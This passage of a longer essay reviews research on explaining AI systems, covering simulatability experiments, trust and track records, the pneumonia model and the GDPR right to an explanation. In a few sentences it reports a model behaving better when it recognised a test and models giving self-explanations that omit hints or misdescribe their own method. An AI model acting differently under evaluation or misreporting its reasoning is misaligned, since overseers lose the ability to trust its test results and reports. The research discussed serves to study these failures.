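There are some signs that the same mechanisms recur. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison cites Anthropic's finding that a model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, which he calls a hint of "an intriguing level of generalization".

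Researchers can now produce and label graphs in large numbers. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort components into labelled groups. On questions like the one about Dallas, it produced a group for the intermediate step (the state) in 97 of 100 prompts. They also labelled 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to read. This removes much of the labour, but it produces 1,000 local explanations and a new way to choose among them, rather than an account of the whole model.

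Arora and colleagues come closer to an account that holds across prompts. They group components that respond to similar parts of the input and have similar effects on the output, averaging the similarity over all the prompts where both components appear. For the questions about state capitals, this recovered the steps that people had previously found by hand. They then had a language model describe each group, and tested the descriptions by using them to predict the group's behavior. Predictions of the groups' effects on the output had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real values, against 0.65 when the descriptions were written by people. The two kinds of description did equally well at predicting the groups' responses to the input. In a different set of prompts, the method found groups responsible for harmful medical advice from the model Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers could use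 them to steer its answers.

Effects can cancel out here too, as in the multiplying model. To prevent this, Arora and colleagues try to keep components with opposite effects out of the same group. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, builds its graph before adding up each component's influence over thousands of positions in the picture. If it added up the influences first, a component whose influences cancelled out would never appear in the graph.

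*Circuit-Diff* (2026) looks for the components behind a single fact by rephrasing the prompt several times. It discards any component that moves in different directions for different phrasings. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but it would also remove a component that, like x₁, had a real effect that depended on something else in the prompt.

These groups and circuits all hold across prompts that researchers had already chosen because they shared something, such as a question about a state capital. Gao and colleagues' circuits also explain one task each. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications would first have to decide which prompts belong together, and the local explanations might not show this.

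## Whether simple explanations help people predict a system

After reading a hundred local explanations, the bank's auditor may well feel that she understands the network. Someone could test her understanding by showing her a new application and asking her to predict the network's decision. Researchers call a system simulatable to the degree that a person can work out its output for a new or altered input.

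Most experiments use one of two tests. In forward simulation, people see an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the new output after a change to the input, such as halving a loan applicant's debt. Both tests resemble de Regt's requirement that a theory's users be able to see its consequences without calculating them.

How well people predict a system is an imperfect measure of how well they understand it. The loan officer who guesses scores from experience can predict well without understanding the system, and someone who knows why a lender approves exactly half of all forms may be no better at predicting an individual decision. But people who ask for a simple explanation usually expect it to show them what the system will do, and experiments can check whether it does.

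### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of how well they understand a mechanism. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, participants rated their understanding of 48 things, such as zips and can openers, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the objects than before. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the same overestimation, called the illusion of explanatory depth, in experts.

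Psychologists have several explanations for this illusion of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work together. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated topic also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, so the drop may partly reflect a general loss of confidence. *The Flatland Fallacy* describes a related bias, in which a simplistic explanation leads people to believe they understand something more complex.

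If that bias applies to AI, simple explanations could make people more confident without making them better informed. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, mostly with people who had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site, where a random forest used seven facts to estimate each borrower's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests, with red and blue shading for the SHAP values. Participants could load more requests or make up their own borrowers.

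They then wrote an account of how the system behaved overall, took a test of eight predictions and saw their results. Of the participants, 107 worked alone online and 40 worked with a moderator watching. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 along the way:

| After | Online | With a moderator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing risk estimates only | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
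| Writing an account | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The SHAP values made the online participants more confident, but after seeing their results they were less confident than they had been before any explanation. They got an average of 2.66 of the eight predictions right, and the moderated group got 2.85. Guessing would give about 1.86, so people had learned a little about the system.

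Everyone who took the test had seen SHAP values, so the study can't show whether the values helped people predict. Almost anyone who gets three out of eight would lower their rating, whatever they had read beforehand. But the study does show that it's risky to judge an explanation by asking users whether they understand, because their answers before the test would have been encouraging.

### Fewer facts and fewer new ideas

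Some accounts are easier to use than others, and length is only part of the reason. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules about which foods or medicines would suit various aliens. They used aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make or check a recommendation, or to decide whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect it.

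The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often terms recurred, and how many newly defined concepts the rules contained, such as a single name for "rainy or windy". New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, for both foods and medicines and in all three tasks. A new name can shorten the rules but gives the reader one more idea to keep in mind, so an account that is shorter in bits may be harder to use.

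The rules in this experiment described the system completely and accurately, and participants could look at them while they answered. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a short, approximate account of a complicated system would help people predict what the system does.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, compared simple and complicated accounts more directly. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The first two experiments used four versions of the model, which relied on either two facts or eight and either showed its formula or hid it. All four gave the same predictions for typical apartments, to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in how well people did came from the presentation. The two-fact formula was

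price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

People who saw this formula were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the other groups was nearly one standard deviation, based on a rough conversion of the published statistics. People who saw all eight facts and their weights guessed worse than the other groups, including those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

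The eight-fact formula was exact, and participants had also read a simple English description of it, but they still could not predict the model well. The formula helped only when it was short enough for people to apply in their heads.

### A visible formula can hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. They invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the two-fact formula valued at

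3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000.

This is far too high, because the formula gives the third bathroom its full value even though there is only one bedroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this price than people who couldn't, though one might expect them to correct it more. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and about a third of a standard deviation in the second, by the same rough conversion.

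Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who later saw the formula were no worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, those who saw the formula were again worse at this, but the difference essentially disappeared when participants saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. A visible formula can therefore make mistakes harder to notice, but such a warning may prevent this.

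The researchers had found the flaw by reading the formula. They saw how much it added to the price for each bathroom and designed an apartment to exploit that. An auditor looking for faults could benefit from the same formula that distracts a loan officer judging one case.

### Can explanations make an opaque model predictable?

Unlike the apartment model, the bank's network isn't simple. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of neural networks. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

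The students first made predictions without explanations, then predicted the same cases again after seeing explanations. Hase and Bansal designed the tests so that only the explanations could improve the predictions. In the forward test, the explained cases were different from the test cases, so an explanation couldn't reveal the answer. The networks were wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't do well just by judging the review or the income correctly themselves.

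They tried LIME and four other methods. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always produces the same output for similar inputs. The prototype method shows a similar example that the network has learned from. The decision-boundary method lists changes that would reverse the output. The last method combined all of these. Students started with an accuracy of about 63% on reviews and 71% on incomes, and it changed by this many percentage points:

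| Method | Reviews | Incomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's improvement on incomes was statistically significant, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes significantly improved counterfactual predictions, by 9.5 points. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty comparisons, and they found two. Some of the other methods may also have helped, but too little to detect with so few students.

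The result for LIME is encouraging for the bank, because loan applications are tables of facts much like the income data. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to explain how a network processes text. In one case, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict how it would classify a garbled version that began "A teary film". Anchor's rule was that "bittersweet" made a positive classification very likely, but the garbled version lacked that word, and the rule didn't show what would happen without it. LIME gave small weights to all five words it listed, including the three that had changed. The network classified the garbled version as negative, and only 7 of 13 answers predicted this.

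Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. LIME and the combination got the highest ratings, but students did not clearly make better predictions with explanations they rated higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A weak relationship is still possible, but a bank that chose the explanations its customers liked best would have little reason to assume they were also the most useful.

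### Why people like simple explanations

People can prefer an explanation because it is simple, even when it is wrong. In 2007 the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published experiments in which people explained an alien's two symptoms. One disease could cause both symptoms, or two diseases could each cause one. People preferred the single disease when nothing else distinguished the explanations, and they needed disproportionately strong evidence to prefer two diseases.

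Some invented figures show how this preference can mislead. Suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, and each of the other two affects one in 20, independently. The chance of having both of the common diseases is

1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400,

which makes them two and a half times as likely as the single disease. Someone who judges by the number of causes will choose the wrong explanation. Lombrozo found that people who committed to a simple but unlikely explanation also went on to overestimate how common its cause was. The preference was not fixed, though. People could overcome it when the probabilities clearly favoured the complex explanation.

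Preferring explanations with fewer causes is often sensible, because several rare things seldom happen together. Samuel Johnson, J. J. Valenti and Frank Keil (2019) found that people treat a simple explanation as more likely before considering the facts, but a complex one as a better fit to them, and choose according to which consideration seems more important. People preferred simplicity more strongly when causes always produced their effects than when chance was involved, and more strongly for physical systems than for social ones.

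This could be a problem for explanations of AI. If people think of a neural network as a physical machine that always works the same way, they may expect its outputs to have simple causes. The bank's applicant might then find "too much debt" a satisfying explanation even if thirty small effects together caused the refusal.

### One decision, the whole system or both

Simple local explanations can also mislead people about how the whole system works. Chromik and colleagues asked six participants to think aloud while they explored the lending system. Some remembered combinations such as "self-employed in rural areas are high risk" but missed that another fact, such as gender, also mattered. Participants could follow the reasons for individual estimates but struggled to tell how typical those reasons were.

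In 2022, Marissa Radensky and colleagues compared local and global explanations of a program that recommends research papers, in a controlled study with 30 people. Both kinds together seemed to help more than either alone when participants had to explain how to improve the recommendations. Global explanations alone appeared to work better than both together for quickly spotting wrong recommendations. The additional detail may have hindered participants, as it did with the eight-fact apartment formula.

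Tobias Huber and colleagues combined global and local explanations of programs that play Pac-Man. The global explanation was a video of important moments, like the summaries described earlier, and the local explanation highlighted the parts of the screen that had most influenced each move. People who saw important moments understood the programs significantly better than people who saw random ones. Adding the highlights made no significant difference in most cases.

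A global account can also be too brief. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues varied the accuracy and completeness of an explanation of a recommendation system. They found that completeness was important for forming a correct picture of the system. The three studies suggest that the best explanation depends on the task, but they don't establish a general rule, because Kulesza's was qualitative and the other two used small or specialised systems. No participants had to explain a difference between two groups, which is what the bank's auditor has to do.

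### When a language model explains itself

A language model can produce an explanation of its own answer when asked. In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed testing these explanations by counterfactual simulation, which checks whether people can use an explanation to predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-4, then one of the best models, often failed this test, and that explanations people found more plausible did no better.

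Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer answers. A model's explanation of how it had summarised a news article helped readers predict its summaries of altered articles. Explanations of medical suggestions helped much less. This may be because an explanation of a summary describes a procedure that readers can apply to another article, whereas medical advice depends on knowledge that a short explanation can't contain.

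The most favourable results come from Harry Mayne and colleagues (2026), who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on about 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. Other language models played the part of the reader. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each explanation achieved:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100% − accuracy without).

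The gain from an explanation is the percentage reduction in wrong predictions. If a reader is right 80% of the time without an explanation and 85% with one, the gain is 25%. The average gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, which suggests that they contained some information about the model that wrote them. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were badly misleading. Language models made the predictions in place of people, who may use explanations differently.

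These results are better than the earlier ones, but they don't show that models describe how they work. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of components estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Someone who believed this description would usually predict the model's sums correctly, because both methods normally give the right answer, but the description would be much less useful for predicting its mistakes.

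Explanations can also leave out something that affected the answer. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints about the answers to questions and identified cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have known that removing the hint would change the answer.

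A refused applicant would most want to know what to change. Mayne and colleagues tested something similar in 2025 by asking models to alter an input so that their own answer would be different. The models usually succeeded, but made much larger changes than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they tended to suggest one too small to change the answer. An applicant who followed such advice might pay off more debt than she needed to, or pay off some and still be refused.

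### Would requiring a verbal account help?

The apartment experiments are the best argument for requiring a simple account. People could predict the model much better when an exact account of it was short, and the model that used two facts was almost as accurate as the one that used eight. If a bank had to give its staff an account they could use, it might find that a much simpler model was good enough. Where only a complex model is good enough, LIME's result on incomes and the recent tests of language models suggest that even an imperfect account can help.

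But these experiments don't show that the account has to be in ordinary language. The people who saw the apartment formula had also read a description in words, so we can't tell which helped them. Chromik notes in *Making SHAP Rap* that adding written reasons to visual cues has helped people understand them, which is some evidence for using words. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal models as a way for scientists to discover that they understand less than they thought. Unlike a sentence, which can be vague enough to fit almost any result, an equation commits its author to definite predictions.

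The experiments also say little about ARC's position, because ARC intends its explanations for an algorithm.

If a rule required only an explanation in plain words, a fluent paragraph could easily satisfy it while leaving people more confident but no better at predicting the system. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to answers from AI could strengthen such illusions, because people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one. A rule could instead require evidence that the explanation works. The bank could ask its auditor to predict the network's decisions on fifty new applications, including some from southerners with short tenancies, and compare her score with that of a colleague who had seen the same past cases but not the explanation. To check whether she understood the 18-point gap, it could ask her to predict the approval rate in a third district.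 Mueller and colleagues suggest combining prediction tasks with interviews, which could show whether she was right for the wrong reasons.

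## Whether justified trust needs an explanation people can follow

Most of the bank's staff will never take such a test. The loan officer sees a score and has a few minutes to decide whether to follow it. Whether she can trust it without an explanation depends on what "trust" means.

An officer may feel trust in the network, which a survey can measure. She may also rely on it, which means acting on its scores whatever she says about them. Whether she is justified in relying on it depends on the evidence she has. An officer who dislikes the network may still follow it because overruling it takes an hour of paperwork. Another may follow an excellent system only because its screen looks professional, in which case she is lucky that it works well, but her reliance isn't justified.

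Writers on trustworthy AI often don't distinguish trust from justified trust. For example, Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, describe explainability as allowing users to comprehend and trust a model's decisions. But trust is only a benefit if the decisions deserve it. They also say that a device that detects abnormal blood sugar is more useful if it shows the patient how to prevent it, which is a reason for explanations that has little to do with trust.

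### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine provides the strongest argument that a track record can be enough to justify trust. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, though it is still uncertain why it works. Patients were justified in taking these drugs because experience and trials had shown that the drugs helped.

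Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one American trial early because participants taking beta-carotene and vitamin A were getting lung cancer more often than the other participants.

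So when people know little about causes, careful testing may be a better guide than a plausible explanation, and a hospital that prefers a readable model to a more accurate one may miss diagnoses. But this argument requires much more than a low error rate. Developers have to specify the system's task, test it on varied patients and find where it becomes inaccurate. They then have to compare it with normal care in a trial that measures patient outcomes, and keep checking it afterwards.

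A few medical systems come close to this standard. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Kristina Lång's team randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with an AI system's help. The team reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. In 2026 it reported that cancers appearing between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI met the trial's criterion for being no worse. The radiologists saw a risk score and marks on suspicious areas, but nobody had to explain how the network recognised a tumour. A health service with similar patients and equipment would have good reason to rely on the system.

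### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this kind of argument into a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produces them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In symbols,

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that has been lucky so far).

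Few people would dispute the inequality. It is hard to know which kind of process one has, though, and Durán and Jongsma list four indicators that can help. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque program to calculate chemotherapy doses.

- **Verification and validation.** The developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of how they built it.
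- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** They look at how well the methods used to design, code and run the program have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists evaluate the program and its results.

None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma also argue that making a system transparent only moves the problem. If a second program explains the first, a doctor needs a reason to trust the second one, which may be just as opaque.

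This is a good argument against accepting an explanation without checking it, but it doesn't show that explanations can't help. The bank's surrogate tree is readable even if the software that built it isn't, and the bank can test the tree against the network. Durán and Jongsma also weaken their position when they add transparency to the list of indicators and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, since they say elsewhere that their theory doesn't require it.

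Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in a program's result is necessary for acting on it but isn't sufficient, since doctors and patients still have to weigh the risks. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the prediction and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor discussing the risks with patients must be able to explain the treatments but doesn't need to be able to explain the algorithm.

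### What a record leaves out

A record says little about rare failures. If a system has passed n independent tests without a serious mistake, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 perfect results, the system might still fail as often as once in 1,000 cases, and that limit holds only if future cases resemble the tests. A test record can also be misleading if the test itself changes the system's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved better when it recognised a test.

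Aspirin's record also had a gap. The drug had been in use for about eighty years when researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They didn't know the mechanism, but they found the link through a better-designed test than the record of past use, comparing children who had the syndrome with children who didn't.

People who know why a system works can foresee some failures before they begin. Suppose the bank's network marks down applicants with short tenancies because, in the years covered by its data, people mostly moved when they couldn't pay the rent. Then a large employer opens in the south, and people start moving there for well-paid jobs. Anyone who knows what the network relies on, and why it used to work, can see that it will refuse good borrowers. Someone who has only an error rate would have to wait for it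 to rise.

In lending, the recorded error rate might never rise, because the bank finds out whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the network wrongly refuses a thousand southerners, the bank records none of those refusals as mistakes.

### Could testing have found the asthma fault?

The same problem affected the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a protective factor. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers on a large American project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network given one patient who died and one who survived ranked the patient who died as the higher risk 86% of the time,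 compared with 77% for logistic regression.

Another of the project's methods produced readable rules, including the rule that asthma lowers risk. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could simply change the weight for asthma.

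More testing of the usual kind would not have exposed the fault. Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die without it (invented figures). A model that predicts 5% will be right however many new asthma patients the hospital tests it on, because they all receive intensive care. Running the model alongside the doctors without showing them its predictions would give the same result. The death rate will rise to 20% only when the hospital starts sending these patients home.

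A trial that used the model to decide which patients went home could reveal this, but some patients might die before it did. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data.

The researchers could have tested the network more safely by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a few hundred records and watching the predicted risk fall. They could also have listed the groups of patients whom doctors sent to intensive care but the network rated low-risk. Neither test requires anyone to understand how the network works internally. Testing each of the 46 facts about a patient separately is easy, but there are 1,035 pairs and far more combinations of three or four.

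But a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma is not obviously a mistake. To recognize it as one, somebody had to know that asthma is dangerous in a patient with pneumonia, and that hospitals treat such patients differently. A readable rule helped because a doctor could see that it was absurd. The missing explanation concerned the medical records more than the network's arithmetic.

Defenders of track records can reply that the model did what it was trained to do, which was to predict who would die under normal care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*. He calls the original model correct for actuarial use, such as by a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A rule against using a system for anything but its tested purpose would have prevented the harm. But to apply that rule, someone must notice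 that predicting who will die under normal care is different from predicting who can safely go home, and noticing this takes some understanding of why the patients survived.

People can miss faults even in a readable model. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer additive model to data on 14,199 patients, they saw that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The original project had missed both, although some of its models were readable too.

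### Do explanations help people rely on the right answers?

Explanations would help justify relying on an AI system if they made people better at judging when to follow it. Many early experiments seemed to show that they do, because people made better decisions with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in almost all of these studies the AI was much better than the people, and would have made better decisions alone than they made with its help. In the experiment on New York apartments, for example, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000 when they worked alone and $232,000 when they had the model's help, while the model's own estimates were off by $200,000.

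Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as LIME's highlighting of the most influential words. For the reviews, only people who got more than 90% right earned a bonus, so copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time, was not enough.

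On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was higher than the AI's own score. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer gave 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either, even when people had written them.

The overall figures hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to help when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. If an explanation raises accuracy by 1 point on the 84% of cases the AI gets right and lowers it by 5 points on the other 16%, the total change is

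0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points,

or almost nothing. (The 1 and the 5 are invented.) On the book reviews, explanations helped when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that its mistakes there were easy to see, so people learned to rely on it less.

People's opinions of the AI were a poor guide to these results. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% found the AI useful with the best human-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations didn't make them significantly more accurate. This is consistent with a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, which found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. That correlation could exist even if explanations didn't improve anyone's decisions.

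### Does it work with doctors?

Explanations have not reliably protected even clinicians from bad AI advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help. A good AI raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. An AI that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations could have shown clinicians that the biased AI was relying on irrelevant areas, but the small improvement was not statistically significant.

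Language models can give their reasons in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a coloured X-ray. In a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues released as a preprint in 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. These doctors averaged 73%, and the others averaged 85%. All 44 had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial didn't compare advice with and without explanations, so it can't show whether the prose made things worse, but neither the prose nor the training was enough to expose the errors.

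The largest comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than people. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

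The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they mostly predate today's language models. They also compare average performance, and there may be other reasons to involve people. But the results cast doubt on the assumption that an explanation and a human decision-maker will make a system safer. If the bank's network is better than its loan officers at predicting repayment, an explanation that encourages the officers to overrule it could make the lending worse.

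### An explanation can hide what a system uses

A network could predict repayment well while using facts it should ignore, so accuracy isn't all that matters to the bank. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether an explanation can hide a system's use of such facts. They asked 47 law students which facts a system should use to decide whether defendants are too risky to release on bail. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted it to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

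Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the facts they wanted used. They also built three explanations that closely matched the model's decisions. They showed each of 41 students either the model itself or one of the explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
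| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these facts | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are very large. They appeared despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

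An explanation can mislead in this way even if its fidelity is 100%. Suppose every southern applicant has a short tenancy and no northern applicant does. The network refuses people because they live in the south, and a surrogate tree refuses them because their tenancies are short. The two agree on every application, but an auditor who sees only the tree will think the district plays no part. She could discover that it does by changing only the district in an application and running the network again.

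This supports Durán and Jongsma's warning that an explanation needs evidence of its own. It also shows that a track record can't settle every objection to a model. The model was right about 83% of defendants, but almost every student who saw how it worked rejected it for reasons other than its error rate.

### Can an expert vouch for the system?

Few people could do such checks themselves, but they may not need to. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have established the whole result alone, so even the experts had to rely on one another. If relying on others is a reasonable way to know something about particles, a loan officer can reasonably rely on an auditor who has examined the network.

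But the auditor needs evidence to vouch for the bank's network. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. Physicists and engineers can explain those scanners, though, as reactor physicists can explain reactors in the nuclear comparison. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of the network. The auditor can still vouch for what she has tested, such as the error rates in each district or the effect of changing an applicant's tenancy, but she shouldn't claim more than her tests support.

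She also needs access to the system itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani let the six remaining law students query the bail model through software that could show, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to prove much, but an expert who sees only the explanation the vendor chose can judge the system little better than a layperson can.

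In the pneumonia project, no single expert had all the relevant knowledge. The people who built the models could see which patterns fit the data, and doctors knew how hospitals treated asthma. They needed a statement both groups could understand, such as "asthma lowers risk." This need to combine knowledge may be the best reason for wanting simple accounts even where a formal one exists. Even if a loan officer never needs to know how the network works, a statistician may need to describe what it does to someone who knows why southern tenants move.

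People who rely on experts have to choose which ones to believe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that a layperson can look at how well the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them and how often they have been right. Agreement counts for less if the experts all depend on the same source, as when three consultants base their opinions on the same vendor report.

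An assurance can also go out of date or not apply elsewhere. Durán and Jongsma note that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a Copenhagen hospital and a New York cancer centre. The auditor should therefore tell the loan officer which applicants she tested the network on and what changes would make her results doubtful. The officer doesn't need to understand the network to report that a new employer has opened in the south, but she does need to know that this change matters.

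The experts must also keep the skills they need to check the system. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. When experienced doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but doctors who lose the ability to find growths themselves will be less able to notice when the AI misses one.

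With all this in place, the loan officer could be justified in relying on the network without being able to explain it. An expert's assurance gives the refused applicant reason to believe the network is usually right, but she wants to know whether it was right about her. To find out, she would need records and software that the bank has.

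## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

An applicant in the European Union can require the bank to give her some of the explanation she needs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that it does, and that giving someone only a formula is not enough.

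### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, but the agency replied that its method was a trade secret.

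The agency gave CK an explanation that was short and easy to follow but probably false. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score. The score rated her credit as very good, so it was very unlikely to be the assessment that had lost her the contract.

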